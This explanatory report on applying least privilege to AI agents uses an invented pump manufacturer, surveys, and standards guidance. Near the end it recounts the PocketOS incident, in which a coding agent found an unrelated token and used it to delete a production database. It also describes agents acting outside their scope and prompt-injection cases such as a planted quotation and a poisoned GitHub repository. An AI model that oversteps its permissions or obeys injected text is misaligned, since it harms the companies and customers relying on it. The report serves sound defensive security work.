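# Least Privilege for AI Agents in Production and Supply Chain Systems

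## AI agents, credentials and the principle of least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that programs and people should have only the permissions their jobs require. It dates from the early 1970s, when computer scientists were working out how to let many people share one machine without reading or damaging each other's files. Companies have long applied it to staff accounts and ordinary software. They now also have to apply it to AI agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools without a person approving each step.

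An agent's permissions limit how much damage its mistakes can do. An agent that can only read a thermometer can at worst misreport a temperature, while one that can also pay suppliers can send money to the wrong account because the model erred or somebody tricked it. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly run in critical infrastructure and defence, so plenty of organisations already use them for riskier work than the agencies advise.

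### An invented pump manufacturer

The running example is an invented industrial pump manufacturer that uses three AI agents. All figures about it are illustrative. The company keeps most of its records in an ERP (enterprise resource planning) system, software that holds a company's orders, stock, suppliers and accounts. It runs its machines with operational technology, the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment.

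| Agent (illustrative) | Work | Production data | Payment data | Customer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Reads sensors on 200 machines, opens about 6 work orders a day | Reads temperature, vibration and repair history; writes work orders | None | None |
| Reorder | Places 40 orders a day among 600 suppliers | Reads stock levels and the production plan | Reads supplier prices and terms; writes purchase orders, which commit the company to pay | None |
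| Pricing | Revises prices in the online shop each night | Reads stock levels and unit costs | None | Reads past orders; writes the prices customers see |

The table lists what the work requires. Suppliers' bank details are on the same ERP record as their prices, but the reorder agent doesn't need them. Past orders in the shop also include names and addresses that the pricing agent doesn't need.

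### From a goal to a tool call

A language model produces text and does not execute anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains how that text leads to an action. The developer sends the model a goal and a description of each available tool, including its name and the inputs it takes. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The developer's application runs the operation, or Anthropic's servers do for a few tools such as web search, and the result is added to the conversation. The model then reads the longer conversation and replies with another request or a final answer.

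Suppose a foreman asks the maintenance agent to check press 114. The model first requests a call to a tool named "read sensor" with the number 114. The application fetches the reading, which shows a bearing running far too hot. The model then requests a call to "create work order", with the machine number and a line describing the fault. The application passes this to the ERP system and gets back an order number, and the model writes the foreman a short report.

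Both systems check the credential that the application sends with each call. A credential is a secret or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. If the credential allows new work orders, the second call succeeds. If the model generates a request to delete a supplier and the credential doesn't allow it, the ERP system rejects the request, however sensible it looked in context. A written instruction to the model ("never change supplier records") is weaker because it makes the unwanted request less likely but doesn't block it. Least privilege for agents depends on the company being able to set limits where the model's text has no effect on them.

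### Permissions, accounts, tokens and scopes

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an authorised operation on a resource, so reading a supplier record and changing it are two permissions. A role is a named bundle of permissions that goes with a job, such as "buyer".

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. The pump maker could give its reorder agent a service account, or let the agent use the head of purchasing's login. With that login, the agent can do everything the head of purchasing can do, and the ERP system's log may show that person's name beside the agent's orders.

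A token is data that a program sends with its requests to show what it is allowed to do. Many systems issue tokens under OAuth, a standard for generating, protecting and delivering them. OAuth is also the main way of authorising agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting models to tools, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can steal tokens that an organisation never changes, shares among several agents or stores badly, and can then act under the agent's name.

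A token's scope determines which operations it permits and on which records. Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in repositories. A user asks a coding agent to summarise the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools. If the user has connected the agent using an older type of token with the broad "repo" scope, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. A newer type of token can restrict the agent to reading that one repository.

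An agent may be able to do more than the permissions on its own account allow. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority to include whatever it can cause to happen through any credential or tool within its reach. If the maintenance agent has a tool that runs commands on a server, and somebody left an administrator's password in a file there, the agent's effective authority includes everything that password gives access to.

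### Time and breadth

The reorder agent might need to move the delivery date of one purchase order back by a week. The company could let the agent use an administrator's password that never expires. This would give the agent standing access, which is permission that stays usable whether or not a current task needs it.

Or the company could set up a credential issuer, a trusted service outside the agent that decides on requests for temporary credentials and issues them. When the agent requests access, the issuer gives it an administrator token that expires after ten minutes. This is just-in-time access, which the issuer grants when a task needs it and withdraws when the task ends or a time limit passes. Anyone who finds the token after it expires can't use it. But until then, the token gives access to the whole ERP system. At one call a second, ten minutes allows 600 calls, enough to overwrite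 the bank details of all the company's suppliers.

Task-scoped access instead limits breadth. The token covers only the operations and records that one task requires, here changing the date on that one order. If the token never expires, somebody could use it to change the same date again next month. The two limits are separate, so a company has to set both. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, observes that existing just-in-time tools for companies put a time limit on credentials and may route requests to a person for approval, but do not derive permissions from the content of the task.

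### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In a February 1973 note about Multics, an early operating system for shared computers, Saltzer credits the principle of least privilege to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency (*The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, 1973). The usual reference is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which Saltzer and Schroeder published two years later. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017).

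The main reason they gave for least privilege was to limit damage from accidents and errors, so the case for it does not depend on there being an attacker. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. On the same page they argue that a system should refuse access unless a rule allows it. A mistake in such a system tends to block someone who should have access, and that person complains. If a system instead allows everything that no rule forbids, a mistake tends to let someone in without anyone noticing. The same is true of agents' permissions. Withholding a permission the task needs (an under-grant) stops the work and gets fixed, while a permission the task does not need (an over-grant) can remain in place for years.

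The 1975 sentence limits the set of privileges but doesn't explicitly say how long they should last. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) restate the principle for agents in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* and say that any extra right an action needs should be removed as soon as the action is complete.

One kind of harm from an over-grant is known as the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates it with what Hardy calls a nearly true story from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a machine can run. Tymshare's staff let the compiler write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics, but the company's billing file was in that directory too. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and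 one of them typed in the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and used it on the customer's behalf. This made the compiler a confused deputy, a program with high permissions that someone tricks into using them for a person who lacks them. Hardy points out that the code for writing the output was correct until the compiler got its extra permission. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would use its own ticket for the statistics file and the customer's ticket for the debugging output. The customer would have no ticket for the billing file to give the compiler.

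Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications and an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. SQL injection is an older, related problem in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers largely fixed it by making the database treat that text strictly as data. A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the developer's and the applicant's. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", doubts that anyone will ever fully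 fix the flaw, and tells designers to assume that an attacker could directly use any tool the model can call.

For the pump maker, the hidden line might be an instruction in a supplier's quotation to change the bank details on the supplier's record. The supplier cannot edit that record, but the reorder agent can if its credential allows it. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it handles that party's material. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the reorder agent from ordering anything once it had read a quotation, since suppliers cannot place the company's orders either. The company would need one process to read quotations and another, with no access to the supplier's text, to place orders.

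### Why companies grant access by role

If the principle is fifty years old, one might expect companies to have been issuing access task by task all along. They issue it by role. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, set out the scheme formally. Their central rule is

exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s))

Here, s is a person, t is a transaction such as "prescribe medicine", AR(s) is the role the person is currently using, and TA lists the transactions authorised for that role. A person can carry out a transaction only if it is on the list for that role. The rule does not depend on the person's current task, so a buyer with one order to place holds every permission that buyers hold.

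Saltzer and Schroeder had written of completing the job, which suggests a task that ends, whereas Ferraiolo and Kuhn wrote of performing a job, by which they meant a post such as bank teller or pharmacist. They tied privileges to roles for administrative reasons. The transactions in a role change slowly, so an administrator can add a new employee to an existing role, switch roles when the employee moves and delete the employee's roles when they leave. They thought this the only logical choice for an organisation with high staff turnover. It also tightened access at the time. *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control*, a NIST bulletin from December 1995, describes less precise systems in which people got more privileges than they needed because tailoring access was difficult or costly. By NIST's timeline, a version of the scheme became a US industry standard in 2004.

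Granting access by task instead of by role would have taken too much labour. If a human buyer placed the pump maker's 40 orders a day, and an administrator spent five minutes granting and withdrawing access for each, that one buyer would require 200 minutes of administration a day. Noyan gives this as the reason companies settled for roles, and argues that it no longer holds for agents. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a program can choose the permissions in milliseconds. A company could also keep its roles. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's rule is an "only if" condition, which allows further restrictions, so the role can remain as an outer limit with a smaller grant for each task inside it. Deciding what to put in the smaller grant is harder, because a language model picks its steps as it goes. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege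 for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable at deployment.

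## How maintenance, reorder and pricing agents come to hold broad access

Agents usually get broad access in small steps. When work stalls, somebody grants one more permission to get it moving, and nobody revokes it. The pump manufacturer's three agents gained their access this way between pilot and production. Their histories are illustrative, like all the figures about the company, but the commercial products and surveys described alongside them are real.

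### Maintenance: a borrowed account and a pilot that outgrew reading

The maintenance agent began as a read-only pilot. The engineers wanted to know whether a model could spot a failing bearing from sensor history, so the agent needed access only to the database of temperature and vibration readings. Because the IT department would have taken two weeks to set up a new service account, the engineers gave the agent the password to the plant's existing reporting dashboard account, which could read every sensor.

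After the pilot worked, the foremen asked for an agent that could open work orders, and later for one that could check whether the store had the right spare part. Both jobs run through the ERP system, where the closest role was "maintenance planner". That role also allows closing and deleting work orders and issuing parts from the store. The agent was already using the dashboard's account, so the engineers attached the role to that account. The dashboard, which only draws charts, can now delete work orders, and the log records both programs under one name. If the agent misbehaves, the company can't disable its account without shutting off the dashboard as well.

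In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes much the same pattern as common, though it gives no figures. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the job looks read-only. The work then expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, which requires write access, and the team grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft also warns against sharing secrets between agents, because nobody can tell afterwards which agent did what, and revoking access becomes slow and incomplete.

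### Reordering: supplied software and coarse roles

A reorder agent touches more systems than a maintenance or pricing agent because an order involves stock levels, supplier emails and payments. Microsoft offers an agent for part of this work, and *Set up and configure the Supplier Communications Agent (production ready preview)* lists the access it requires. The administrator creates a user for the agent, preferably a dedicated one, and gives it five roles across the supply chain software and Dataverse, a database service behind Microsoft's business applications. Two of the roles are named after the agent, and two are basic roles that the article also assigns to human staff. The fifth, Environment Maker, is a general role for people who build apps and automated workflows, and a company has to grant it even if it only wants the agent to chase late deliveries.

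The mail connection also covers more mail than the task requires. To use the agent with a private mailbox, a buyer has to set the software to track all email messages, even though the agent reads only mail from suppliers' domains when it looks for changes to orders.

Stoneridge Software's installation guide, *How the AI-Powered Supplier Communications Agent Transforms Vendor Collaboration in Dynamics 365*, tells the administrator to authenticate both of the agent's connections with the same service account. The pump maker set up its own agent similarly. An expired password would have stopped every connection at once, so its administrator set the password never to expire.

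An agent's vendor decides which roles it requires, and a customer who removes one may break the agent. The vendor can also extend the agent after the customer has reviewed it. For example, supplier communication is now one part of a broader Microsoft agent that, according to *Procurement Agent overview (production-ready preview)*, also evaluates the impact of suppliers' changes.

Vendors can supply agents with narrow roles. Microsoft also makes an agent that processes suppliers' invoices in Business Central, an ERP system for smaller companies. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent (preview)* describes a separate user account whose default permissions cover only the data, pages and actions needed for that job. Microsoft had to define those permissions, which few customers would do for themselves.

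The pump maker's ERP system had no role for an account that only reorders, so the agent got the "purchaser" role, which allows 11 operations. The agent uses four of them on an ordinary day. Over the years, the role had come to include adding suppliers, editing their bank details and approving invoices, because buyers in a small department cover for each other.

The purchasing team later connected the agent to the payment system because suppliers were complaining about late payments and the team wanted it to look up which invoices the company had paid. The payment system offered only one role for outside programs, which could read, create and release payments. The team gave the agent that role but then went back to answering the complaints by phone, and the agent has never used the connection.

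Changing one setting can be enough to let an agent act on its own instead of only making suggestions. Microsoft's *Test supplier communications features (production-ready preview)* treats reading suppliers' mail and writing reminders as two independent features and suggests testing whichever one the company needs first. A company can therefore use only the reading feature. Sending reminders without a person's review is a further option, off by default. If an administrator turns it on, the company should reconsider any of the agent's roles that seemed acceptable when a buyer checked each message.

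### Pricing: one review at launch, then no owner

The pricing agent can see customers' names and addresses because the online shop's only permission for reading orders includes them. When the security team reviewed the agent's access before launch, the agent suggested prices for one product line and a manager typed them in. Six months later the agent was entering every price itself, but nobody had repeated the review because it was only on the launch checklist.

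Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says agents end up with broad access because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt one that has become useful. Companies plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes", he told Zorz (2026) in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. The launch review may also be limited. AIwire (2025), reporting on a survey by the identity-software company SailPoint, writes that employees usually get access through managers and a structured approval process, while agents often get it directly from IT, faster and with little oversight from other departments.

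The analyst who set up the pricing agent has since moved to another department, and an earlier version of the agent, abandoned after a trial, still has a working key to the shop. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) explains why this happens with programs more than with people. Several company systems record when an employee starts and leaves, but a program has no such dates and can gradually fall out of use without anyone deciding to retire it. Programmers also write credentials directly into code, so removing an old account may break something that nobody remembers.

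Abandoned agents seem to be common. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, a 2026 press release, reports that companies had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many of these had real credentials that nobody cleaned up. The 31% covers all the stopped pilots, not just those that left working credentials behind. A survey report that Token Security commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also names weak decommissioning as a long-term risk.

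### How common excess access is

Two figures turn up often in discussions of excess access. Both come from before companies used agents widely, and both need some unpacking.

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) found that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It drew on more than 500 risk assessments of customers' accounts on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds. The accounts belonged to people and ordinary programs. More than 60% of them had used no permissions in 90 days, so the 1% figure mixes dormant accounts with active ones that hold too much access. More than half were "super admins", with every permission available. The three clouds had over 40,000 permissions, so an administrator who held them all and used 400 would still have used only 1%. The figure therefore depends partly on how finely the cloud providers divide their permissions. The gap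 is still very large, and it had barely changed in the 2024 edition, which put use at 2% overall and 3% for programs. Microsoft was selling a product that finds unused permissions, and both reports recommend it.

A GitHub workflow is a script that runs automatically, for instance to test code whenever a programmer changes it. GitHub gives it a temporary token for accessing the repository. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) studied 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and found that 99.8% had permission to change the repository's contents when, in the researchers' view, read access should have been enough.

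The study did not determine what access each workflow needed. At the time, GitHub gave every workflow write access unless its author added a line to restrict it, and only 900 workflows had such a line, so the 99.8% figure mostly shows that almost nobody changed the default. Some of those workflows must have needed write access, since the sample leans towards workflows with a reason to write. The team found its repositories by searching for activity by GitHub's own bot up to July 2021, and describes the sample as focused on cases where changing the repository is an expected side effect.

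GitHub (2023) later made read-only tokens the default for new organisations and for new repositories that don't belong to an organisation, but didn't change existing ones. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it analysed still declared no permissions. It treats them all as having full write access, but some may be read-only because they belong to newer repositories. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) examined 12,915 jobs (the parts of a workflow that run as a unit) from highly starred repositories and judged 46.3% over-privileged. The studies use different samples and definitions, so the drop from 99.8% to 46.3% isn't a measured improvement. The default clearly matters a great deal, though, because few developers changed it when it was too generous, and there is little reason to expect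 busy teams setting up agents to behave differently.

### What the 2026 surveys asked

The evidence on agents themselves comes mostly from surveys. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Cequence Security, which sells controls for agents, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 48.5% were very confident and 45.5% somewhat confident that their agents don't have more access than they need. EMA also asked how their organisations give agents access, and SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports the answers.

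| How agents get access (EMA survey, 202 respondents) | Share |
|---|---|
| Least-privilege access scoped to the task | 32.7% |
| Broad standing access, reviewed periodically | 38.1% |
| Broad access, rarely or never reviewed | 7.9% |
| Full permissions of whoever deployed the agent | nearly 11% |
| No consistent process | almost 9% |

The press release describes everyone outside the first row as running on broad standing permissions. The answers support that for 46% of respondents, or about 57% if the deployer's full permissions count as broad. Even so, the answers to the two questions are hard to reconcile. If 94% are confident and 67% don't scope access to the task, at least 61% must be in both groups. SecureWorld also reports that 47% can't reliably list all their agents, and many of those people must have been confident about the access of agents they couldn't list. However, the 94%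 includes people who were only "somewhat confident", so the contrast may be weaker than these figures suggest.

In the same survey, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. According to TechInformed, 29% of all respondents reported a measurable impact, and 36% reported a near miss that somebody caught in time.

In October 2026, Zorz reported for Help Net Security on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The article's comments on the results come from Illumio. Seven in ten respondents said that AI now decides and acts on its own in cases where a person would have had to approve first a year earlier. While 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. When asked to name their two main controls for AI, only a quarter picked an explicit definition of what an agent may do,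 the lowest share for any control. The other three quarters may well have such definitions but rank them below their top two.

Survey results can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In the EMA survey, 3% of organisations acknowledged that agents share or inherit credentials from people or service accounts. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, also based on a survey, concludes that most agents lack distinct identities and inherit existing permissions. Estimates of how often agents overstep vary too. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, reports that agents had exceeded their scope at 53% of organisations. In the survey that Zorz reported, about a quarter of respondents had seen an agent connect to a system without approval,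 and about a quarter had seen one access data it shouldn't have.

These surveys recorded what managers believe about their companies, not the permissions that agents actually held, and the sponsors often sell products meant to fix the problem. Even if the 202 respondents were a random sample, sampling error would put the 33% figure anywhere between about 26% and 39%. The surveys also count organisations rather than agents, so a figure like 65% is compatible with agents that rarely overstep. If each agent independently had a 5% chance of overstepping at least once in a year, a company with 20 agents would have a 64% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.95²⁰), and nearly 40% of EMA's respondents ran more than 20. The surveys also can't show whether excess permissions caused the incidents, because an agent can do the wrong thing with access that it needs.

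When asked in surveys how they grant access, many companies admit that it is broad. Because this admission is against their own interest, it is probably more reliable than the confidence figures.

### Whether an agent is just another service account

Almost everything that went wrong at the pump maker could have happened with an ordinary script. Long before any programs contained a language model, they were running under other users' accounts and staying active after their owners had left, as the cloud and GitHub figures show. On this view, the access problem with agents is an old one, and companies should apply the service-account rules they already have and often ignore.

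Microsoft's July 2026 guidance warns that a wrong permission may do more damage on an agent than on a traditional service account, because an agent can work across several systems within one task. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose, rather than reusing a service account. In the SailPoint survey, 72% of respondents also said that agents pose a greater risk than traditional machine identities, though this reflects their opinion rather than measured risk.

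The disagreement is partly about terminology. The dedicated identity that Microsoft recommends is a service account if the term means an account that belongs to a program, and Stoneridge Software's guide calls it one. Microsoft's actual objection is to reusing accounts, which was bad practice for scripts too.

A more substantial argument is that agents are less predictable than ordinary software. Microsoft's 2023 report advised companies to track the "predictable behavior patterns" of programs and cut their permissions to fit. That works well for a backup script that does the same thing every night, but less well for an agent that chooses its steps as it goes. The difference is one of degree, though, because ordinary software's needs can vary too. Moazen and colleagues describe a widely used GitHub component that lists changed files. It needs permission to read pull requests (proposed changes)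 when a pull request triggers it, but no permission at all when anything else does.

A backup script acts for the company, but a reorder agent may act under its own identity, with permissions a buyer has lent it, or under some mixture of the two. According to Microsoft's guidance, teams consistently fail to settle whose authority an agent uses, and after an incident the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it or under what role. Existing service-account rules don't usually cover that case. It is therefore sensible to keep agents on the same register as other programs, give each its own account, and record whose authority it uses. The account can stay the same for years, since Microsoft advises making only the extra permissions temporary.

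### Taking an inventory

The pump maker can't reduce its agents' access until it knows what that access is. It is better to start from the credentials than to ask each department for a list of its agents, because nobody remembers the abandoned pricing pilot and the lists would miss it. The administrator of each system exports every account, token and key that a program uses, and the company then matches them to agents. If a credential matches no agent, the company assigns it an owner or promptly revokes it.

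In comments to SecureWorld, Cequence's security chief, Randolph Barr, suggested asking two questions about each agent. The first is what it is doing compared with what the company meant it to do. The second is whether it has its own access or inherited the permissions of whoever created it. Barr says companies constantly miss the second question.

For every permission, the inventory records six things:

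- **System:** where the permission applies, including mailboxes and automation tools as well as the ERP system.
- **Operation:** what it allows, such as reading or deleting. A role has to be expanded into its separate operations, because "purchaser" tells a reviewer very little.
- **Records reachable:** everything the access rules allow, which is usually more than the agent has opened so far.
- **Expiry:** the date on which the permission ends, or "never".
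- **Owner:** a named person who can explain why the agent has it.
- **Last use:** the date from the system's own log. This works only if the agent has its own account, since a shared account's log mixes several programs together.

For the reorder agent, the result looks like this. Rows group operations that have the same answers.

| System (illustrative) | Operations | Number | Records reachable | Expiry | Owner | Last use |
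|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Read stock, production plan and supplier records; create purchase orders | 4 | All stock and plans; 600 suppliers, including bank details | Never | Head of purchasing | Today |
| ERP | Change purchase orders; cancel them | 2 | Every open order | Never | Head of purchasing | 47 days ago; 5 months ago |
| ERP | Add, edit and delete suppliers; record deliveries; approve invoices | 5 | All suppliers, deliveries and invoices | Never | None | Never |
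| Purchasing mailbox | Read mail | 1 | All mail, including staff matters | Never | Head of purchasing | Today |
| Purchasing mailbox | Send and delete mail | 2 | Any recipient; all mail | Never | None | Never |
| Payment system | Read, create and release payments | 3 | Every supplier payment | Never | None | Never |
| Automation tool | Create, edit and delete workflows; create connections | 4 | The whole purchasing workspace | Never | Project lead, since left | 9 months ago, at setup |
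| File store | Read, edit and delete contracts | 3 | All supplier contracts | Never | None | 8 months ago, in the pilot |

In the past 30 days, the agent used five of its 24 permissions, or 21%. Deleting the other 19 would remove two that it needs for changing and cancelling orders when a supplier is late or goes out of business.

A short log will often miss a rare job. If a job comes up at random about once every 90 days, a 30-day log has an e^(−30/90), or 72%, chance of missing it. A 90-day log, the period Microsoft's cloud reports use to classify an account as inactive, would still miss it 37% of the time, and a full year's log about 2% of the time. Tools that suggest permissions from past use have the same weakness. GitHub released one that monitors workflows and recommends the minimum permissions they require. If such a tool monitored the file-listing component only on days when nobody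 proposed a change, it would recommend no permissions, and the component would fail at the next pull request.

The log can also show a permission as used when it gives the agent more access than it needs. The agent reads supplier records every day, so that permission counts as used, but it also exposes bank details that the agent has no reason to see. If a hidden instruction in a quotation made the agent edit a supplier's record, the log would show the edit permission as used too. Last use is a good way to choose which permissions to ask about first, but somebody who knows the work has to decide which ones the agent should keep. At the pump maker, the head of purchasing can name a reason for only two of the 19 unused permissions.

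The company also has to add up an agent's permissions across systems. Microsoft's guidance describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but the combination allows actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Procurement agents are especially prone to this problem. Logan Consulting, writing about Microsoft's procurement agents, describes a design that combines supply chain software, a database, an agent builder, an automation tool and a mail system, and recommends an owner for each boundary. That is sensible, but an owner who sees only one boundary won't see the agent's combined permissions.

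At the pump maker, the finance department sees a program in the payment system that has never made a payment, and the purchasing department sees an account in the ERP system with an ordinary buyer's role. Only the combined list shows that one account can add a supplier, order from it, record a delivery that never came, approve the invoice and release the money. An account that can create workflows in the automation tool can also set up one that keeps running after the company switches the agent off, so the inventory has to include any workflows and connections that the agent's account has already created.

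## What can go wrong with standing access

The reorder agent's account at the pump maker can add a supplier, order from it and pay it. This access could remain in place for years without harming the company. It can lead to harm in four ways: an outsider steers the agent, a thief steals a credential or takes over a connected tool, the agent makes a bad judgment, or another agent trusts its bad output. These routes depend on different parts of the access, so a control that stops a thief may not stop an outsider from steering the agent.

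### Four routes to harm

An outsider can steer an agent by prompt injection without an account at the company, and the possible damage depends on which permissions the agent holds while it reads the injected text. A time limit alone does little, because a hidden instruction in a quotation reaches the reorder agent while it is working and its credentials are valid. Removing permissions does help. In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. A token limited to reading the task's one repository would have prevented this.

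The developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. The reorder agent has all three, because it can read supplier contracts, it reads quotations, and it can send mail to anyone. It has never sent a message, so the company could remove that permission without affecting the agent's work.

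Standing access is most useful to a thief, who can use a copied credential at any time. The reorder agent's password, for example, works around the clock. If the company instead issued a two-minute token for each of the agent's 40 daily orders (illustrative figures again), a working credential would exist for at most 80 minutes a day, and a stolen one would expire within two minutes. Expiry helps less if the attacker takes over a tool connected to the agent, because that tool may receive a new token with every task. The damage then depends on what each token allows.

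An agent can also do damage without an attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies give the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. The risk depends on everything the agent can actually do, including with any credential it can find, because a model that misreads a situation may use permissions nobody meant it to have. Narrower access reduces the number of possible mistakes, but it doesn't prevent mistakes within the agent's job, such as setting a bad price.

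An agent's mistake can cause harm through the access of other agents that rely on its output. Suppose the reorder agent misreads a supplier's price of $48 for a casting as $4.80 and enters it on a purchase order. The ERP system lowers the pump's unit cost, and that night the pricing agent cuts the pump's price in the online shop below the cost of making it. Both agents used only the permissions their work requires. An inventory that covers one agent at a time won't reveal this risk, and shorter-lived tokens won't reduce it.

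### A hypothetical procurement attack

These routes can combine. In May 2026, the Australian agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published guidance that includes a hypothetical scenario about a procurement agent. It begins with an ordinary decision made for convenience and ends with an attacker approving payments. The table follows the scenario's steps and adds what narrower or shorter access would have changed at each.

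| Step (hypothetical) | With narrower access | With shorter access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It evaluates the permissions only at deployment. | The agent could read contracts but not change them, and could not approve payments unless its work required it. | Each permission would end with its task, so an over-grant would not outlast the launch review. |
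| 2. Other agents come to rely on the agent's outputs and trust its actions. | No change | No change |
| 3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. | If the tool had its own small credential, the attacker would get only the tool's access. | An attacker who arrived between tasks would find nothing usable, but could wait for the next task. |
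| 4. Through carefully crafted requests, the attacker modifies contracts and approves payments without triggering alerts. | The contract changes would fail. Any approvals would cover only the transaction the agent was working on. | Little change if the attacker acts during a task |
| 5. The logs record everything under the trusted agent's name, which delays detection. | A separate identity for the tool would show where the requests came from. | No change |

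The attack could have ended at the third step. The tool was low-risk on its own and became dangerous only because it carried the agent's permissions, so a separate credential for the tool would have left the attacker with very little. Even without that credential, narrower permissions for the agent would have blocked the contract changes at the fourth step. Whether they would also have blocked payments depends on whether the agent's job of managing procurement approvals included approving payments, which is unclear from the scenario. If it did, the attacker could still have misused whichever approval was in progress.

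Shorter access would have helped mainly by removing unused permissions, and it works only if systems check permissions at every call. In another hypothetical scenario in the guidance, a customer support agent relies on authorisation decisions it stored at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component can therefore still reach account functions that should have required a new check for each request.

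The pump maker's reorder agent meets most of the conditions in the procurement scenario. It does not use its permissions for contracts, invoices and payments, so deleting them would not interrupt its work. An attacker who took over one of its tools could then no longer use the agent to change a contract or pay anyone.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted a company's production database in nine seconds, with no attacker involved. The deletion depended on a forgotten token that had far more access than its purpose required. Companies keep such tokens for purchasing and factory systems too.

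PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Railway, a hosting company, ran PocketOS's database. On Friday 24 April, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes away from real customers. PocketOS's founder described what happened in a post the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

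The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it also authorised every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. Crane writes that nobody at PocketOS knew this. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation.

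The deletion appeared to have erased the volume's backups too. The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

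Railway gave its own account a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab confirms there that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that Railway's interface deleted the volume immediately. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it permits everything. Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and that a project token could cover just one environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token had account-wide access, the broadest level. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much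 access.

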